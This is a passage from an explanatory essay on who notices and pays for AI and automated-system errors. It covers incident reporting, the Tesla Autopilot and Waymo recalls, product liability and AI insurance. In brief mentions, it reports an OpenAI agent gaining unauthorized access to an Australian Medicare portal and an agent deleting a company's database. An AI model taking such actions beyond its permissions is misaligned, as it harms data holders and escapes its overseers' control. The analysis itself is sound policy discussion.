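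The FDA's database of problems with medical devices, long known as MAUDE, covers a wider range of incidents because manufacturers must also report malfunctions that have not yet hurt anyone. If an AI tool misses a bleed on a brain scan and the patient dies, the hospital must tell the FDA and the manufacturer, which then investigates and files its own report. FDA staff can compare the case with reports from other hospitals. But this happens only if someone at the hospital connects the death with the software. A radiologist signed off on the scan, so the hospital may consider the miss a human error and report nothing. Doctors and patients can also report problems but don't have to. The FDA warns against using the database to calculate or compare error rates, because many problems go unreported and nobody records how often people used each device.

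Article 73 of the EU AI Act (2024) will create a similar duty for high-risk AI. It allows an incomplete first report, so an unfinished investigation is no excuse for missing the deadline. According to BABL AI's *EU Commission Seeks Feedback on Draft Guidance for AI Incident Reporting*, a hiring algorithm that excludes candidates because of their gender or ethnicity is one example of a serious incident. An employer who discovers this must tell the provider. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the employer must report the incident itself, according to the law firm Freshfields. The national authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days and inform the European Commission. Those measures can include a recall or a ban on sales, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

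Regulators, courts and insurers can respond to a failure only after someone notices it. A rejected applicant can't tell from one letter that the algorithm discriminates, since the pattern shows up only across many applications. The EU AI Act covers incidents that lead to harm "directly or indirectly", but people are less likely to report an incident when its link to the harm is indirect. Article 73 of the Act also doesn't require providers to report how often people used the system.

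The European Commission originally expected these rules to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, so the duty will probably begin on December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring.

Pilots can confidentially report mistakes that harmed nobody to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA. For example, a pilot might report entering the wrong altitude into the autopilot and correcting it in time. NASA staff remove the names, look for similar reports and warn the people who can fix the problem. In return for reporting, the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation. Voluntary reports can't provide an error rate, but a near miss can reveal the same cause as an accident. Most people who use AI at work have no comparable protection, so a lawyer who finds a fake citation just before filing has little to gain by telling anyone.

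### When the report comes late

In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents accessed an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI was late to report it. Data breach laws fit such cases badly. Australia's law requires the organization that holds the data to report a breach, but that organization may not know when another company's agent gets in, while the agent's developer can check its logs.

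The AI Act's reporting deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that rarely reads its logs can report later than one that monitors them continuously. Delay also affects people who had nothing to do with the original incident. If the same weakness gives an agent unauthorized access to a system once every ten days, a 60-day delay allows about six more cases that an immediate warning might have prevented.

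### Tesla's Autopilot recall

In August 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. It reviewed 956 crashes, and in 59 of them the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before the impact. NHTSA's main complaint was about how the car kept drivers attentive.

The Washington Times (2024) reported that NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. This gap had led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. According to NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume*, Autopilot's controls and warnings were in some circumstances insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. Tesla reached a similar conclusion in its own filing, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

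On December 12, 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled every model with any version of Autopilot, about 2 million cars. It conceded that the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", as quoted in NHTSA's *RQ24009 Open Resume*. The remedy was a software update that, according to Teslarati, added checks when drivers turned on Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function, and when they used it off highways or near traffic controls. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would lose access to Autosteer.

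By January 2026, 98.8% of the recalled cars had the update, according to figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't show whether drivers watch the road. In April 2024, NHTSA had closed its first investigation and opened another into whether the update worked. Updated cars had continued to crash, and drivers could easily reverse part of the update. The agency followed up with a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024).

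A fall in crashes wouldn't be enough to show that the remedy worked. If crashes with Autopilot dropped by a fifth, it might be because drivers were more attentive, or because they found the warnings annoying and used Autopilot a fifth less. To tell which, regulators would need to know how many miles people drove with Autopilot on before and after the update.

Courts blame a lawyer who doesn't check an AI's citations, even if the tool's design encouraged the lapse. NHTSA instead expected Tesla to anticipate that drivers would stop paying attention and to design the car accordingly.

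### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's cars have no driver to supervise them, so the company's software has to handle even the rarest situations.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers | 16 collisions, no injuries |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses | No collisions |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but didn't stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | Floodwater swept away an empty car |
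| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | 13 cars entered such zones in April and May |
| November 2026 (two recalls) | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes, and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | One collision |

Cars recalled in this way don't usually go back to a garage. Waymo had fixed the problem of its cars hitting gates and chains months before the first recall in the table, but US law still requires a company to notify the regulator of a safety defect, as NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains. Some of those barriers were clearly visible, and a competent driver would have avoided them, according to NHTSA's comments in Santa Monica Daily Press' *Waymo recalls 1,200 self-driving cars following minor collisions*.

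The school-bus failure came from an August 2025 update that changed how Waymo's software predicts what other road users will do. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, the software sometimes identified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between November 5 and 17.

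Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while children travel to and from school. An NHTSA official asked the company whether it would do so (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district's police chief said Waymo declined because it disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk (quoted in Wilkins, 2025, *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*).

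In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the known violations had happened after it. The fix was therefore incomplete, but it may still have made violations less frequent. The faulty update had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and the period after it lasted almost a year. If there were 20 violations in the two months and 30 in the following year, for example, most would have come after the fix, although the monthly rate had fallen by three quarters. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). A citation requires a camera or a police officer to record the violation, so some violations may have gone uncited.

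A company's report to a regulator can make a problem look rarer and less severe than it is, as Waymo's filing on flooded roads did. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says only that an empty car detected potentially impassable water on April 20 and "proceeded at reduced speed". According to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026), a creek in San Antonio then swept the car away, and crews recovered it four days later. The filing also doesn't mention that another empty Waymo had got stuck in high water in the same city on April 4.

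In the construction-zone cases, several cars often made the same mistake on the same day. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one entry into a construction zone in Phoenix on April 11, five on April 19, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18, when cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo stopped its freeway service, updated the software and began resuming service on June 25. On November 5, three of its cars entered another closed construction zone near San Francisco. The next day, one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

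On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo also suspended its freeway service in other states and filed two more recalls on November 19. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recalls covered all of its driverless vehicles. Waymo was still working on the remedy for closed lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

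### Safer on average, but restricted

Waymo's average record is very good. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of average human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

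The first row implies about three crashes with serious injuries, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Waymo produced these figures, but it publishes the underlying data. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach for the first 56.7 million miles, although it also came from Waymo. According to NPR, independent analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

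The human figures in the comparison exclude freeways, so they don't show whether Waymo is safer than people on the roads where California banned it. And 271 million miles are too few to say much about deaths. Even with no deaths, the cars would need 275 million miles to show that they match the human benchmark.

One argument against restricting such a system is that its passengers still have to travel. If the averages hold, every million miles of city driving that moves from Waymo to human drivers adds about three crashes with injuries. Waymo cited its record in earlier disputes and called the recent episodes "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, described passing a school bus as an "edge case". She also said that society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies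 were open about safety (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

Others want self-driving cars to do better than the average driver. "I think they need to be held to a higher standard," said Robert Sumwalt, former head of the US agency that investigates transport accidents, in CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). One reason is that an average may not show who bears the risk. A road worker behind a row of cones gains little from fewer collisions at city intersections. Mistakes also repeat across a whole fleet until someone changes the software. The absence of injuries so far may be partly luck, and one of Waymo's engineering directors told Baron that collisions at freeway speeds are more severe.

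Much of this disagreement goes away if the restriction is narrow. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles everywhere, while a robotaxi has 0.5 on 99% of its miles and 40 on the 1% that run through construction zones. The robotaxi's average is 0.9. Banning it entirely would raise the rate to 4, but giving only the construction zones to human drivers would lower it to about 0.54. A good average therefore supports letting the system operate but doesn't show that it should operate everywhere.

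The regulator has to compare the system with people in the same situation. Human drivers pass stopped school buses too, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often they do so before deciding on the recall. California's freeway ban is broader than the problem, since most freeway miles have no construction. A ban limited to construction zones would restrict the cars less, but it would rely on them to recognize the zones, which they had failed to do. Waymo could avoid planned closures by adding them to its maps, but that wouldn't work for an unexpected police stop.

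### Who pays for the error

Liability law determines how much of the loss the injured person bears. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A person who suffers harm must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence. If the technology's complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one once the claimant shows it is likely.

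The directive also limits how far a developer can reduce its liability by blaming the person who should have caught the error. If a defective tool and an inattentive doctor together injure a patient, the developer owes the patient just as much as it would without the doctor's mistake, though it may be able to recover part of that from the doctor. But the court can reduce the award if the injured person was careless.

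Many of the losses in the earlier cases fall outside the directive, which covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of non-professional data. A company like PocketOS couldn't use it to claim for a deleted business database, and a client couldn't use it to recover money lost because a lawyer cited a nonexistent case. They would have to rely on contracts, which software companies usually write to limit their own liability, or prove negligence.

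Courts have also yet to settle whether a rare error proves that an AI tool is defective, meaning that it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect. If a tool misreads one scan in 100,000 and the best radiologists misread one in 100, a court that compares averages would probably say that a single misreading doesn't prove a defect. A court that asks whether a competent person would have made that particular mistake might say it does, much as California's DMV did with the construction zones.

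Rulings so far have depended on how reasonable it was to rely on the tool. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$800 to a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement discounts. The tribunal saw no reason for him to have checked the chatbot's answer against another page of the same website. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in which a driver using Autopilot had been reaching for his phone. Tesla's share came to about $243 million, including punitive damages, and the company said it would appeal.

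OpenAI, by contrast, won a defamation case in Georgia in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist checked and did not believe it, and the judge gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong. Such warnings cost a developer almost nothing. If they are enough to avoid liability, users and the people affected by their decisions bear most of the loss, and the developer has less reason to make errors rarer or easier to notice.

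### Why insurers are cautious

Companies can insure against the loss, but insurers have become wary of AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader clause that excludes any use of AI from several kinds of professional and management policy. Without such clauses, an ordinary policy may cover AI errors that the insurer did not consider when setting the price.

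Insurers struggle to price rare errors because they have few past losses to learn from. Suppose a firm uses a tool 100,000 times a year, and each uncaught error costs $1 million. If the tool has made no errors in 30,000 trials, its error probability could still be as high as 1 in 10,000, for an expected loss of $10 million a year. It could also be 1 in 10 million, for an expected loss of $10,000, and 30,000 trials are too few to distinguish the two rates. An insurer will find few customers if it charges for the higher loss and may go bankrupt if it charges for the lower one.

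Insurers also have difficulty with correlated errors. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, its annual payout will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years, so a modest reserve is enough. If all the firms use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. The average is the same, but 50 years of premiums at the expected cost would cover only half of one bad year. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company's AI, but not thousands of losses at once from one provider's mistake.

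Waymo's cars can be insured even though crashes are rare and the cars run identical software. Most crashes involve one Waymo car at a time, the damage is limited, and insurers can base a price on hundreds of millions of miles of driving. If the five cars that entered construction zones on one day had crashed, the losses would have been correlated but small for an insurer. A fault in a language model that thousands of companies use could be far more expensive.

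Some insurers sell dedicated AI policies. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI tools since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched cover through Lloyd's of London for losses that arise when a tool performs worse than expected. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, for example, the policy could pay. Armilla can price this risk more easily because it can test the tool beforehand. But if a tool still answers 99.9% of questions correctly, as expected, a policy like this might not pay for the error the customer fears most, a single wrong answer that ruins them.

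Insurance can also give users less reason to check for errors, since it covers their losses. Insurers usually respond with a deductible, so the customer pays the first part of each loss. With a $1,000 deductible on a $10,000 loss, the user bears a tenth of the loss, as in the earlier worked example. An insurer can instead make cover conditional on precautions it can verify, such as separate backups or limits on what an agent may delete. It will usually cap the payout as well, leaving the company or the people harmed to bear any loss above the cap.
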